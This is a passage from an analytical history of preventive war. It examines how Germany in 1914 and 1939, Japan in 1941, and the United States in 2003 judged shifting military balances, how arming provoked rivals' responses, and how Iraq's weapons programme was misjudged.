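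Diplomacy was less hopeless than it seemed in Berlin. By June 1914 Britain and Germany had drafted agreements on the Baghdad railway and on Portugal's colonies, while Britain and Russia were quarrelling over Persia. But a spy in the Russian embassy in London had told the Germans that Britain and Russia were planning naval talks, and when the British foreign secretary denied it in parliament, Bethmann stopped trusting him. Bethmann's pessimism about Britain was understandable, although a few more years of peace might have proved it wrong.

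Germany's worst misjudgement was about what war would achieve. Van Evera notes that Bethmann spoke of a "brief storm", but Moltke had told the Kaiser in 1905 that the next war would be a long struggle between whole peoples, which would exhaust Germany even if it won. Moltke still recommended war, relying on a plan that had to defeat France in six weeks and was likely to bring in Britain. These dangers were foreseeable at the time, so calling the decision a misjudgement does not depend on knowing that Germany lost.

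The war destroyed the Russian power that Moltke had feared. The tsar fell in 1917, and in March 1918 Germany forced the new Bolshevik government to give up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces. Germany lost these gains eight months later when it was defeated in the west. By the late 1930s the Soviet Union had a larger army than Russia had planned to have by 1917, and the heavy industry to equip it.

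## Did Japan in 1941 and Germany in 1939 read the balance correctly?

Japan's leaders accurately forecast their country's decline in 1941, and Hitler was right in 1939 that Germany's lead in weapons over Britain and France was about to shrink. Both governments were much worse at predicting how a war would turn out for them. Hitler had also settled on conquest long before his lead began to close, so the closing window explains his decision to fight less well than it explains Japan's.

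### What Japan's leaders knew

By the summer of 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years. In July its troops occupied southern Indochina. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, which soon cut off about 80 per cent of Japan's oil, and Britain and the Netherlands joined the embargo.

Japan used just over 32 million barrels of oil in 1941, according to CIMSEC, an American centre for maritime security. That is about 2.7 million barrels a month. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) puts the country's oil stockpile at 18 to 24 months of normal use, but much less if Japan began a large campaign.

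Japanese officials disagreed about when the oil would run out. According to the US Army historian Louis Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, said in September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, estimated that it would last two years. Their dates were more than a year apart, but under all three estimates the navy would be stuck in port by the end of 1943.

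The naval forecast was firmer because it was based on ships the United States had already ordered. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by 70 per cent, with 18 aircraft carriers among the new ships. Japan's forecast of the naval ratio, given by Record, left out losses in battle.

| Year | Japanese naval tonnage as a share of American tonnage |
|---|---|
| Late 1941 | 70% |
| 1942 (forecast) | 65% |
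| 1943 (forecast) | 50% |
| 1944 (forecast) | 30% |

In the Pacific alone, Japan was ahead for the moment, with ten carriers to the Americans' three and ten battleships to their eight, because part of the American fleet was in the Atlantic.

Record calls the forecast correct. During the war the United States built 8,812 naval vessels and Japan built 589. Those totals count vessels of every size, so they don't give a ratio of tonnage, but they leave little doubt that the naval balance was shifting toward the United States. The Japanese army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, also correctly warned a month before the attack that the gap in aircraft would widen quickly. Japan built 3,200 combat aircraft in 1941, compared with 1,400 for the United States. In 1944 it built 8,300, compared with 37,500 for the United States.

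The American economy behind these numbers had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity. The balance of existing forces reflected only part of that advantage. Saito (2015), an economist writing in a Toyo University journal, notes that the American military budget was only 2.1 times Japan's when the war began, a far smaller gap than in steel or total output. Japan was already close to the most it could produce, while the United States had barely started to mobilise. Morton writes that by the end of 1941 Japan had mobilised industry and manpower so fully that the change to total war was hardly noticeable.

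Japanese commanders understood this. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, said that anyone who had seen Detroit's car factories and the Texas oil fields knew Japan could not win a naval race. He promised to "run wild" for six months or a year, but had no confidence in a second or third year of war.

### The forecasts of defeat

The army had also hired economists to study how long each country could fight and to find weak points in the economies of Japan's possible enemies. Their group was known as the Akimaru unit, after the officer who ran it. After the war Hiromi Arisawa, a leading member, said that the army had burned their report because it contradicted the army's earlier decision to go to war.

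Kuniaki Makino (2019), a historian of economics who has studied the surviving copies of the report, thinks this story is wrong. Army publications cited the report openly in 1942, and Arisawa himself appears to have listed it as a reference in 1944. It was also less blunt than the story suggests.

In July 1941 the economists reported that Britain could not sustain a major war alone but could with American help. They expected that within 12 to 18 months of entering the war, the United States would have munitions to spare for other countries as well. The one serious weakness they found was shipping. If Germany and Italy sank more than 500,000 tons of British shipping a month, American supplies would no longer save Britain, because Britain and the United States together could not build much more than 6 million tons a year.

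That figure was far too low. The economists had added America's best year of shipbuilding, 1919, to Britain's best year, 1920, without allowing for electric welding or for building ships from prefabricated sections. In 1943 the United States alone launched 12.5 million tons. The only promising way the economists had found to beat Britain and America therefore depended on their worst estimate.

In a companion study of Germany, the unit concluded that German strength would peak in 1941 and fall from 1942 unless Germany beat the Soviet Union within about two months. It also recommended that Japan advance south to gain resources. In Makino's reading, the two studies together showed that neither Japan nor Germany could win a long war, but left open the chance that a quick German victory in Russia might bring down Britain. Readers could find support in the studies for almost any policy.

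The army seems to have found support for its own views in the unit's work. In an earlier paper, Makino notes that the unit's ideas closely resemble the plan for ending the war that Japan's leaders adopted on 15 November 1941. Under that plan, Japan would work with Germany and Italy to defeat Britain first, and the Americans would then lose the will to continue. One economist outside the unit heard that it had told the army a war with America would be all right. Takekatsu Endo, a superior of the officer in charge, remembered the scholars giving in to the mood around them and adding that even such a strong economy could surely be broken.

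Earlier in the year, studies like these had held the army back. The unit's experts on Japan reported that the country could not fight a war twice the size of the one in China. In January the War Ministry's supply planners judged that Japan could manage a southern campaign of up to two years if the Soviet Union stayed out, but that a longer war would be very dangerous. In March they estimated that the country's material strength would drop to 75–80 per cent of its starting level in the first year of war and 65–70 per cent in the second. An officer who helped draft the June 1941 policy recalled a general belief that Japan would like to take the south by force but couldn't.

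After the embargo, Tojo asked the same planners to revise their estimate, assuming that war would start on 1 November. It hardly changed, and they still could not promise anything beyond two years. But by then the leaders expected that staying at peace would exhaust Japan too.

The Total War Research Institute, which the government had set up in 1940, is harder to assess. In *Reflection by Prime Minister* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025), Shigeru Ishiba said that both the institute and the Akimaru unit had predicted inevitable defeat. That oversimplifies the unit's findings. Morton writes that in August 1941 the institute's researchers forecast the course of the next six months and called for an invasion of the Dutch East Indies in November and surprise attacks on British and American territory in December. Their work prompted the army and navy to agree on a strategy. Both accounts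 of the institute may be accurate, because its researchers could have expected Japan to lose a long war and still planned the opening, which was the part the military planners used.

### How the war was supposed to end

Morton describes a Japanese plan to seize the oil, rubber and other resources of south-east Asia, fortify a ring of islands around them, and then negotiate. No Japanese leader proposed to invade the United States. Instead, Japan would make each island so hard to retake that Americans would prefer a settlement.

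The plan was weakest on how the war would end. In a paper prepared for a conference on 6 September, Japan's military leaders wrote that an American surrender was close to impossible, but that "a great change in American public opinion" might end the war. They thought Japanese victories in the south or Britain's surrender could bring about such a change. Nagano told his colleagues that it was natural not to know what would happen in five years.

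Japan's leaders judged American will by a very different standard of evidence from the one they applied to oil and ships. Nobody had estimated how many casualties Americans would accept or explained why they would stop fighting just as their new fleet arrived. Record traces part of the Japanese confidence to a belief that Japan had a stronger will than the United States, since many officers regarded Americans as soft and divided.

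The hope that Britain would surrender depended on Germany, whose advance into Russia was already slowing in the autumn. The Akimaru unit had warned in July that a long Russian campaign would drain German strength, so Japan's leaders could have considered this danger. Van Evera thinks that if Japan had waited until the spring of 1942 it might never have attacked, because by then a German victory looked much less likely. But Japanese planners had a military reason not to wait, since they wanted to move south in winter, when the Soviet Union could not easily attack them from the north.

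Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor also made a compromise less likely. Yamamoto wanted to destroy the Pacific Fleet so that it could not interfere with the conquest of Southeast Asia. Japan needed Americans to tire of the war, but the raid, though an operational success, united them behind fighting until Japan was defeated.

The Japanese army had at one stage preferred to take Malaya first and bypass the Philippines, hoping to delay American entry. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft in the Philippines would then lie across its supply line. It also insisted that the United States would fight if Japan attacked Britain. Record thinks Japan's leaders failed to see how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to persuade Congress to declare war over British and Dutch colonies. The navy was right to worry about its supply line. But Japan was counting on American public opinion to end the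 war, and it should have thought more about how its attack would affect that opinion.

### Was every alternative worse?

Some scholars accept all of this but don't think Japan's leaders chose irrationally. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted by HistoryNet, wrote that the decision for war "appears to have been rational" by the usual test of whether decision-makers consciously try to get the most of what they value. Copeland agrees, and in a commentary published alongside Levy's essay *Preventive War*, he describes the attack as a desperate choice of the lesser evil.

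Record gives the fullest version of the argument. The United States wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina before it would resume trade. Japan's leaders feared that if they agreed, Manchuria, Korea and Formosa would be next, and the country would depend permanently on American goodwill. If they refused and did nothing, the economy would gradually weaken. Record doubts that any great power would have accepted either outcome, though he blames Japan's aggression for leaving it with these choices.

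This is persuasive as an account of how the leaders reasoned, but it depends on how bad they thought giving in would be. Suppose a favourable peace after a war was worth 100 to them and a lost war was worth 0. If giving in was also worth 0, any chance of a favourable peace justified fighting. If giving in was worth 30, they needed a chance of more than 30 per cent, which nobody had claimed. Nagano thought giving in was worse than defeat, arguing that a nation which perished without fighting would lose its soul as well. For anyone who believed that, even an accurate forecast of defeat was no reason to keep the peace.

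Other senior figures did not share Nagano's ranking. Mitsumasa Yonai, an admiral and former prime minister, warned against risking sudden ruin to escape a gradual decline. On 14 October Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe urged Tojo, then war minister, to "give in for a time" over China to avoid war with the United States. Tojo refused, Konoe resigned, and Tojo replaced him as prime minister.

Under the constitution, the prime minister could not overrule his ministers or command the armed forces. At a Senshu University event in 2019, Makino and the historian Toshikazu Inoue linked such divided leadership to choosing a high-risk policy. This division made retreat difficult because the army could block any withdrawal from China.

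People tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and Levy cites Japan in 1941 as a good example. This would help explain why leaders who accepted the gloomy figures for oil and ships did not ask for equally good figures on how the war might end.

Sagan and Record are right that the attack was not madness. But in the war Japan lost everything the United States had asked for, as well as Manchuria, Korea and Formosa, and its cities were left in ruins. This was already clear before the war. In October 1940 Yamamoto predicted that in a war with America, Tokyo would burn to the ground three times.

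### Germany's lead in arms

Hitler was in a much stronger position in 1939. Van Evera's figures for military spending show a very fast reversal.

| Period | Military spending |
|---|---|
| 1930 | Britain and France together outspent Germany by about 6 to 1 |
| 1933 | Britain and France together outspent Germany by about 2 to 1 |
| 1935 | Germany passed the two combined |
| 1937–38 | Germany outspent the two combined by about 2 to 1 |
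| 1939 | Germany was still ahead, but the gap was closing |

Between March 1933 and March 1939 Germany spent about 50 per cent more on arms than Britain and France combined. It was unlikely to keep that lead. In 1929 Britain and France had produced 17 per cent of the world's manufactures and Germany 11.1 per cent, so they could outbuild Germany once they switched their factories to weapons. Germany had also bought its weapons earlier, and more of them would soon be out of date.

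On 22 August 1939 Hitler told his generals that the moment was more favourable than it would be "in two or three years' time". He said Germany had to strike or face "certain annihilation sooner or later". He invaded Poland ten days later.

The first half of this forecast was reasonable. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), argues that shortages of steel and foreign currency were already holding back German arms production in 1939, while Britain and France were speeding up theirs. If so, Germany's lead was shrinking. Hitler had worried about this since at least late 1937, when he argued for an aggressive policy largely on the grounds that German superiority would fade.

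A day after Hitler's speech, the French chief of staff, General Maurice Gamelin, came to the opposite conclusion. He argued that France might be stronger in a few months, but that Germany would gain much more because it would have the resources of Poland and Romania. Each man could have been right about the future he had in mind. Gamelin was thinking of a Germany that went on taking over its neighbours without a fight, whereas Hitler was thinking of one that stood still while its rivals armed.

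Hitler's forecast of "certain annihilation" does not follow from his forecast that Germany would fall behind in weapons. Falling behind would have cost Germany the ability to conquer its neighbours, but they would still have needed a reason to destroy it. Britain and France had not attacked when they were spending six times as much as Germany. Hitler described a closing window of opportunity to his generals as a window of vulnerability.

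### Had Hitler already chosen war?

Hitler's decision to fight in the west first, which Van Evera attributes to windows, went against his stated preferences. He had hoped for a partnership with Britain and considered the defeat of France useful only as a means to expansion elsewhere. His stated reasons for attacking in May 1940 were that the balance of forces would stay so favourable for at most about six months, and that France would attack Germany if he turned east without defeating it first.

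The second reason weakens the case for windows as an independent cause. Hitler feared a French attack because he intended to invade the Soviet Union. If he had given up that aim, the danger would have largely disappeared. His ideology created the window in this case, so ideology and windows are not quite the rival explanations that Van Evera suggests.

Hitler repeatedly gave similar reasons. In the summer of 1940 he hurried to defeat Britain before it could replace the equipment lost at Dunkirk. In 1941 he attacked the Soviet Union while its army was still recovering from Stalin's purges, which had killed about half its officers, and before the United States could enter the war in force. That December he declared war on the United States, partly to sink its ships before their defences were ready.

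Some of these opportunities were real. The Soviet army was in poor condition, and French resistance collapsed in 1940. But Hitler found urgent reasons to attack four different enemies in less than two years, so he probably wanted to expand anyway and was choosing when to attack.

Timing still mattered a great deal. If Hitler had expected his lead to last until 1943, he might have waited, and his opponents would have had more time to arm, find allies or remove him. His generals might also have resisted an earlier or less favourable war. The expected loss of that lead explains much of why the war came in 1939, but a German government with the same arms forecast and no wish for conquest would have had little reason to fight.

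### How the judgements compare

The table leaves aside how far each government had brought the danger on itself by provoking the embargo and its rivals' rearmament.

| Judgement | Japan in 1941 | Germany in 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Right, with good figures | Right that its lead in arms was closing |
| Consequences | Right to expect coercion, probably wrong to expect attack | Wrong that falling behind meant annihilation |
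| Alternatives | Probably wrong that giving up China was worse than war | Wrong, since it could have stopped expanding |
| Result of war | Wrong that America would accept a compromise | Right to expect early victories, wrong about the whole war |

Whether Japan judged the consequences correctly is the most debatable question. Tojo feared that the United States would use any agreement to gain strength and then attack. American officials did want time, but mainly because they regarded Germany as the greater threat. The army and navy chiefs, George Marshall and Harold Stark, favoured restraint in the Pacific, and in November Stark supported a temporary agreement to avoid a war with Japan. He and the army's planners wanted to finish the defences of the Philippines first, so Tojo was right that a delay would make the Americans stronger. There is much less evidence that they would have used that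 strength to attack a Japan that had left China.

Germany's early victories make its judgement of war look better than Japan's, but Hitler underestimated how many countries would eventually unite against him. Germany conquered Poland in weeks and soon after defeated France, which it had failed to do in four years of fighting after 1914. By the end of 1941, however, it was at war with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, whose combined industry was far larger than that of the two rivals whose rearmament had worried Hitler in 1939.

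## How do states create the windows they fear?

Germany and Japan both helped cause the decline their leaders feared. When they armed or expanded, other states responded by arming or forming alliances. German and Japanese leaders then took this response as proof that those states had always been hostile, and fighting now seemed better to them than fighting later.

### How arming can backfire

Suppose a state has 100 units of force and its rival has 80. The state feels unsafe and adds 20 units. The rival is richer and adds two units for each of those, or 40 in total.

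| Stage | State | Rival | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the build-up | 100 | 80 | State, 1.25 to 1 |
| The state has built and the rival has not yet replied | 120 | 80 | State, 1.5 to 1 |
| The rival has replied | 120 | 120 | None |
| Both do the same again | 140 | 160 | Rival, 1.14 to 1 |

The state has spent a lot of money on arms and will end up without its advantage. But for a few years, while the rival is still training and equipping its new forces, the state is stronger than it has ever been. If conquest takes an advantage of 1.4 to 1, the state can conquer its rival during those years but not before the build-up or afterwards. Its general staff will correctly report that the rival is growing twice as fast and that now is the best time to fight. They may not mention that the rival would have stayed at 80 if the state had not armed.

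A state that builds up its forces gains a temporary advantage because its rival takes time to respond. Van Evera points out that an arms race shifts the military balance unless both sides build at exactly the same pace. Secrecy makes it less likely that they will, because a rival can't respond to a build-up it hasn't noticed. Van Evera also expects states to respond with larger build-ups when their leaders think conquest is easy, since a rival's new forces then look more dangerous and more like preparations for an attack. Before 1914, all the continental powers planned to open a war by attacking, and Good Authority, a political science website, argues that these preparations increased everyone's fears.

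### Self-encirclement

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder tries to explain why some governments continued this pattern when they could have noticed it and stopped. He blames the belief that a state can be secure only if it expands. A state that acts on this belief frightens its neighbours into allying against it, which is known as self-encirclement. Its leaders then treat the hostile alliance as a reason to expand further.

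Snyder thinks the belief comes from domestic politics. Groups that profit from empire, arms or economic self-sufficiency support one another's projects and tell the public that national survival depends on those projects. Many eventually believe it themselves. Germany's government antagonised two great powers at once by satisfying such groups. Landowners got tariffs on grain, which hurt Russian exporters, and the navy and heavy industry got a fleet that alarmed Britain.

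Leaders also misjudged how their rivals would react to threats. According to Snyder, German naval strategists believed that Britain would use its fleet to strangle German trade but would not seriously resist German efforts to catch up. German leaders likewise thought that the Entente, the loose alliance of France, Russia and Britain, was bent on destroying Germany but would fall apart in a showdown. A government that believes its rivals are hostile but will back down will respond to encirclement with more threats.

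Snyder found similar ideas in most great powers, but Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were better at backing down when they met resistance. Since his explanation is domestic, he has to show why the same kinds of interest groups did more harm in Germany and Japan. He points to their late industrialisation, which he thinks gave narrow interests unusual power. This is plausible, but two extreme cases are limited evidence for a theory.

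### Germany from 1898 to 1914

Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, wanted a fleet strong enough to frighten Britain into sharing bases and markets. *Strategy and Arms Races* (Echevarria, 2015) explains that he hoped two German capital ships for every three British ones would be enough. A navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the target to 38. Tirpitz assumed that Britain would not ally with another naval power.

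Britain allied with Japan in 1902, then settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. It also outbuilt Germany, which had 38 battleships, old and new, to Britain's 69 by the time the naval race wound down in 1913.

British leaders had several reasons for these agreements. Snyder (2003) writes in *Imperial Temptations* that the Boer War was draining the treasury while European powers challenged Britain at sea, so Britain made up with its lesser rivals to concentrate on Germany. The alliance with Japan was mainly a precaution against Russia. Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024) note in *Recognising the German Challenge* that historians now disagree about the older view that the German navy laws drove British naval policy from the start. But after Japan sank most of the Russian fleet in 1905, Germany's was the only unfriendly navy in Europe large enough to worry Britain.

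In 1905 Germany tried to separate Britain from France by provoking a crisis over Morocco. It threatened France and expected Britain to stand aside. The French premier sacked his foreign minister rather than resist, but Britain supported France. In *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, Stevenson (2016) finds that the crisis did little to speed up the growth of armies but encouraged Britain to strengthen its ties with France and Russia.

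The Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 had more serious military effects. Russia accepted Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia largely because the Russian army was in no condition to fight. According to Stevenson, this humiliation pushed Russian leaders to rearm and, in 1910, to reorganise the army, which let it mobilise faster. The planners wanted an army that could fight in any direction, and they moved troops back from the most exposed part of Russian Poland, but officials in Berlin and Vienna concentrated on the faster mobilisation.

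Germany was disappointed by the outcome of a second Moroccan crisis, at Agadir in 1911. Some officials argued that the fleet had failed as a means of pressure and that a bigger army might do better. The government then passed army laws in 1912 and 1913. Echevarria thinks diplomatic failures like Agadir did at least as much as fear of Russia to produce them. The 1912 Balkan war also contributed to the second law, because it strengthened Serbia at Austria-Hungary's expense.

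France replied to Germany's law of 1913 by lengthening military service. Mental Floss' *The Arms Race Shifts into High Gear* reports that the French premier presented his bill less than a week after the German one. He must have had it drafted earlier, so the dates alone are weak evidence that France was responding to Germany. The French government said it needed more men on the frontier in case of a surprise attack, which fits a response to Germany. But the army also wanted them for its new plan to invade Germany as soon as war began.

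By 1914 Germany was at the temporary peak shown in the example. In March Moltke told Bethmann that Germany had already carried out most of its 1913 law, while the French law had temporarily made the French army worse. Two-thirds of the French army's men were new conscripts, who would be trained by 1916. By then Belgium, which had passed its own army law in 1913, would also have stronger garrisons in fortresses that Germany needed to capture quickly. Germany would struggle to pay for another military buildup, since spending on the fleet and then the army had pushed its budget into deficit.

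### Japan from 1937 to 1941

Japan began a secret naval build-up in 1937, after leaving the treaties that limited the main navies. The treaties had held Japan to three-fifths of America's battleship tonnage, which many Japanese officers resented. But the treaties had also restrained the United States, which could afford to build far more.

In 1938 Congress agreed to enlarge the navy by about a fifth, partly because of Japan's war in China. Van Evera writes that the American reply began in earnest only after the fall of France in 1940, and this delay gave Japan its brief lead in the Pacific. Congress approved the largest American programme in July 1940, when American leaders feared that Germany would defeat Britain and that the United States would face hostile fleets in both oceans. This timing suggests that Japan was not the programme's main cause, and the United States would probably have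 built many of the ships even if Japan had stayed at peace. Japan signed an alliance with Germany that September, which made it harder for Americans to treat the two dangers separately.

The oil embargo was much more clearly a response to Japan's actions. After Japanese troops entered northern Indochina in September 1940, the United States stopped selling Japan scrap iron but kept selling it oil. Explaining this policy on 24 July 1941, Roosevelt said that cutting off the oil would probably have driven Japan to seize the Dutch East Indies a year earlier. By then Japan was taking bases in southern Indochina, from which it could attack the Indies anyway, and within days Roosevelt froze Japan's assets.

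Japan had moved south partly to secure raw materials, and as a result it lost most of its oil. Snyder describes this as a pattern in Japanese expansion, in which each conquest left self-sufficiency out of reach. Japan's leaders didn't see the American reaction as a reply to their policy. They agreed in 1941 that if the United States rejected their terms, it would reveal its "true intention, which is to bring Japan to her knees".

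### Germany from 1935 to 1939

Hitler gave his neighbours more reason to arm than the Kaiser had, although Van Evera argues that his talk of peace lulled them at first. In March 1935 a British government paper gave German rearmament as a reason to spend more on defence, and France lengthened its military service. France also did so because its birth rate had collapsed during the First World War and it would soon run short of 20-year-olds. Hitler announced conscription that month and presented it as a response to the French decision.

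Later British and French measures followed German moves more closely. France began a large arms programme in September 1936, six months after German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland. Britain introduced conscription in April 1939, weeks after Germany occupied Prague in breach of the Munich agreement. German rearmament had therefore created Hitler's lead in 1939 and also prompted the British and French rearmament that was about to end it.

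### How much would have happened anyway?

Russia would have grown stronger after 1905 even if Germany had never threatened it. It was recovering from a lost war and a revolution, and Stevenson credits a run of good harvests after 1909 with calming unrest and raising government revenue. Germany also had no influence over the size of Russia's population. France and Russia had formed their alliance by 1894, before Tirpitz's first navy law, although Germany had made that alliance easier by letting its own treaty with Russia lapse in 1890.

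Suppose the rival in the example would have grown from 80 to 100 whatever the state did. Then only half of its 40 new units were a response to the state's build-up. The state would have lost its advantage even if it had built nothing, and the build-up gained it only a few years in the lead.

It can also be hard to tell which state was reacting to which. Stevenson warns that describing an arms race as action and reaction doesn't explain how it starts. He thinks Russia's reorganisation in 1910 is the strongest candidate for the start of the land arms race before 1914, which would mean Germany was reacting to Russia. But if the story begins with the Bosnian crisis, Russia was reacting to Germany and Austria-Hungary.

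The 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *arms race prior to 1914 armament policy* traces the race to new technology and an old European culture of war, and gives almost no role to provocation. This explanation fits the navies better than the armies. Stevenson estimates that equipment took less than a quarter of continental army budgets, and most of the army laws were about calling up more men.

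Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If a rival's build-up is a response to provocation, it should begin or speed up afterwards, as French rearmament did after Germany remilitarised the Rhineland. Timing is less reliable when another event came between the provocation and the build-up, as the fall of France did before the American naval programme.

The rival's stated reasons for arming are better evidence of whether it was provoked. In confidential files from before 1914, Stevenson finds that governments armed mainly to deter an attack, to do better in the next crisis, and to win if war came anyway. In the autumn of 1912, Russia kept about 350,000 men in the army who would normally have gone home, which strengthened its position in the Balkan crisis without committing it to war. All three purposes involve an opponent, so the files fit the view that rivals were provoked into arming better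 than the view that their buildup would have continued regardless.

Historians can also ask whether the build-up slowed when relations improved. Germany began putting its army ahead of its fleet in the winter of 1911–12. The naval race then lost momentum and relations with Britain improved, which suggests that much of the British building had been a response to Germany's. Russia, by contrast, settled a dispute with Germany over Persia and the Baghdad railway in 1911 but kept rearming, so its build-up depended less on how Germany was behaving at the time. But a rival may keep arming because it doesn't trust the improvement. Britain sped up its rearmament after the Munich agreement of 1938, and Hitler's actions soon justified that decision.

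By these tests, the oil embargo was mostly a response to Japan's actions, and the rearmament of Britain and France in the 1930s was mostly a response to Germany's. The American naval programme was partly a response to Japan but mainly to Germany. Russia's growth before 1914 was mostly independent, although the Bosnian humiliation influenced how much of its new revenue Russia spent on the army.

### Could they have reversed course?

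A state can create a real window of vulnerability for itself, but its leaders can also exaggerate how strongly a rival will respond. Prussia's defeat of Austria in 1866 led Napoleon III to attempt army reforms. By 1870, when the elder Moltke wanted to forestall these reforms, the French legislature had weakened them and was already looking for savings. Stevenson concludes that Prussia's advantage had not shrunk.

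A state that stops provoking its rival can be safe without regaining its old lead. In the example, if both sides stop at 120 and conquest requires a 1.4 to 1 advantage, neither can conquer the other. Britain's settlements with France and Russia after 1900 show that a great power could give up some quarrels and end up safer.

Germany had a similar chance with its fleet. According to 1914-1918-online, critics inside and outside the German government pointed out that Britain could afford more ships and that the rivalry was damaging German diplomacy. Britain tried several times between 1906 and 1912 to negotiate a limit. In 1912 Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in return, but Britain refused because neutrality would have left France exposed. Germany cut back on the fleet anyway but moved the money to the army, which reassured Britain and alarmed France.

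The concessions a state must make to reverse course can also grow quickly. In July 1941, just before the embargo, Roosevelt proposed that Japan withdraw from Indochina in return for a guarantee of Indochina's neutrality and access to its raw materials. In November Japan offered to leave the southern half if the United States would supply oil again. By then the Americans also wanted Japanese troops out of China, which Japan's leaders thought was too much. Japan might have got better terms had it stopped before occupying southern Indochina.

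Copeland's theory requires a government to think its decline is unavoidable. If its rival is responding to its own policy, the government has little basis for thinking so until it has changed that policy and waited to see what the rival does. Japan could not wait long because its oil was running out. Germany had several years after the Agadir crisis to try this, but used them to enlarge its army twice.

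## Was the 2003 invasion of Iraq based on a misjudged weapons programme?

American intelligence agencies believed in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They were wrong about all three, whereas Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 were at least right that their rivals were arming. But scholars disagree about whether the mistake caused the war, because President George W. Bush's government may have had other reasons to invade.

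### What the agencies expected

In September 2002, during the debate over attacking Iraq, several members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, by the committee, notes that the agencies had never before written one about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They finished the estimate in October.

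According to the *Key Judgments* from the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but would probably have one within the decade if nobody stopped it. The date would depend on how Iraq got enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb.

| Route to a bomb | When Iraq could have one |
|---|---|
| Buying the material abroad | Several months to a year after getting it |
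| Enriching its own uranium | 2007–2009 |
| Enriching its own, with suitable equipment in 2002 and everything else in place (judged much less likely) | 2005–2007 |
| View of the State Department's intelligence bureau | No date, because it saw no convincing evidence of a full programme |

The main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme was its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the technical experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else, though it agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were most likely for artillery rockets. It refused to predict a timetable for "activities it does not now see happening", and called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa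 "highly dubious".

The agencies were more confident about the other weapons. They thought Iraq had started making mustard gas and nerve agents again and probably had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. They also thought most of its biological programme was larger than before the 1991 war, and that the programme was partly in mobile laboratories. The Air Force's intelligence director disagreed that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread these agents, because the newest drone was small and looked better suited to reconnaissance.

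The public version of the National Intelligence Estimate was less cautious than the classified one. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) omitted "We judge that". The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the missing words.

### What investigators found

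Because the United States occupied Iraq, investigators could search the country and question its officials. The Iraq Survey Group, a team led by the CIA, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it steadily decayed afterwards. Iraq had also destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and the group found no credible sign that it had made more. Iraq had given up its biological programme by 1996.

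The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, examined why US intelligence agencies had misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. Its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) concluded that the agencies had been right about almost nothing except that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

The agencies had reason to be suspicious because they had previously underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 they expected Iraq to have no nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the 1991 war they discovered a large hidden programme that was much closer to producing one. The commission thought it reasonable to suspect afterwards that Iraq was hiding weapons again, but found that analysts had come to treat this suspicion as true unless someone disproved it.

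The tubes had the same dimensions and material as tubes for rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. But if evidence that the tubes suited centrifuges made a nuclear programme more likely, evidence that they suited rockets should have made one less likely. Iraq's skill at concealment was a reason to lower the estimated probability of a programme only slightly, but analysts should still have lowered it.

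Nearly all the information about mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Some intelligence officials had serious doubts about Curveball before the war, but nobody told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech to the United Nations.

The nuclear forecast also lacked a known start date. In the 1990s the agencies thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb once it began a serious effort. In 1997 they admitted that they did not know whether that effort had begun, so they could not tell how much time was left.

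### How rational leaders could fight a mistaken war

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows how a rational government might attack a rival that has no weapons programme. Most models of preventive war treat shifts in power as given, but in this one the rival chooses whether to arm. New weapons take time to build, so the government has a chance to attack first, though it may not notice the programme in time.

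If a state were certain to notice a rival arming, there would be no war. It could threaten to attack as soon as the rival began to arm, so the rival would have no reason to begin. There would also be no war if the new weapons would harm the state less than a war would, because the state would then let the rival arm.

| | The state would probably notice | The state would probably not notice |
|---|---|---|
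| The weapons would harm it more than a war | The rival does not arm, and there is peace | War is possible, even if the rival has not armed |
| The weapons would harm it less than a war | The rival arms, and there is peace | The rival arms, and there is peace |

A simplified example shows how the mistake can arise. Suppose a rival state would gain 10 from a secret weapon and the other state, the defender, would lose 10. The rival must give up 2 to build it. A preventive war would stop the programme, but the defender would lose 2 and the rival would lose 6.

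The defender attacks only if it notices the programme. If it has an 80 per cent chance of noticing, arming is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 − 2 = −4.8 to the rival, so the rival does not arm. If the chance is only 25 per cent, arming is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 4, and the rival is tempted to arm.

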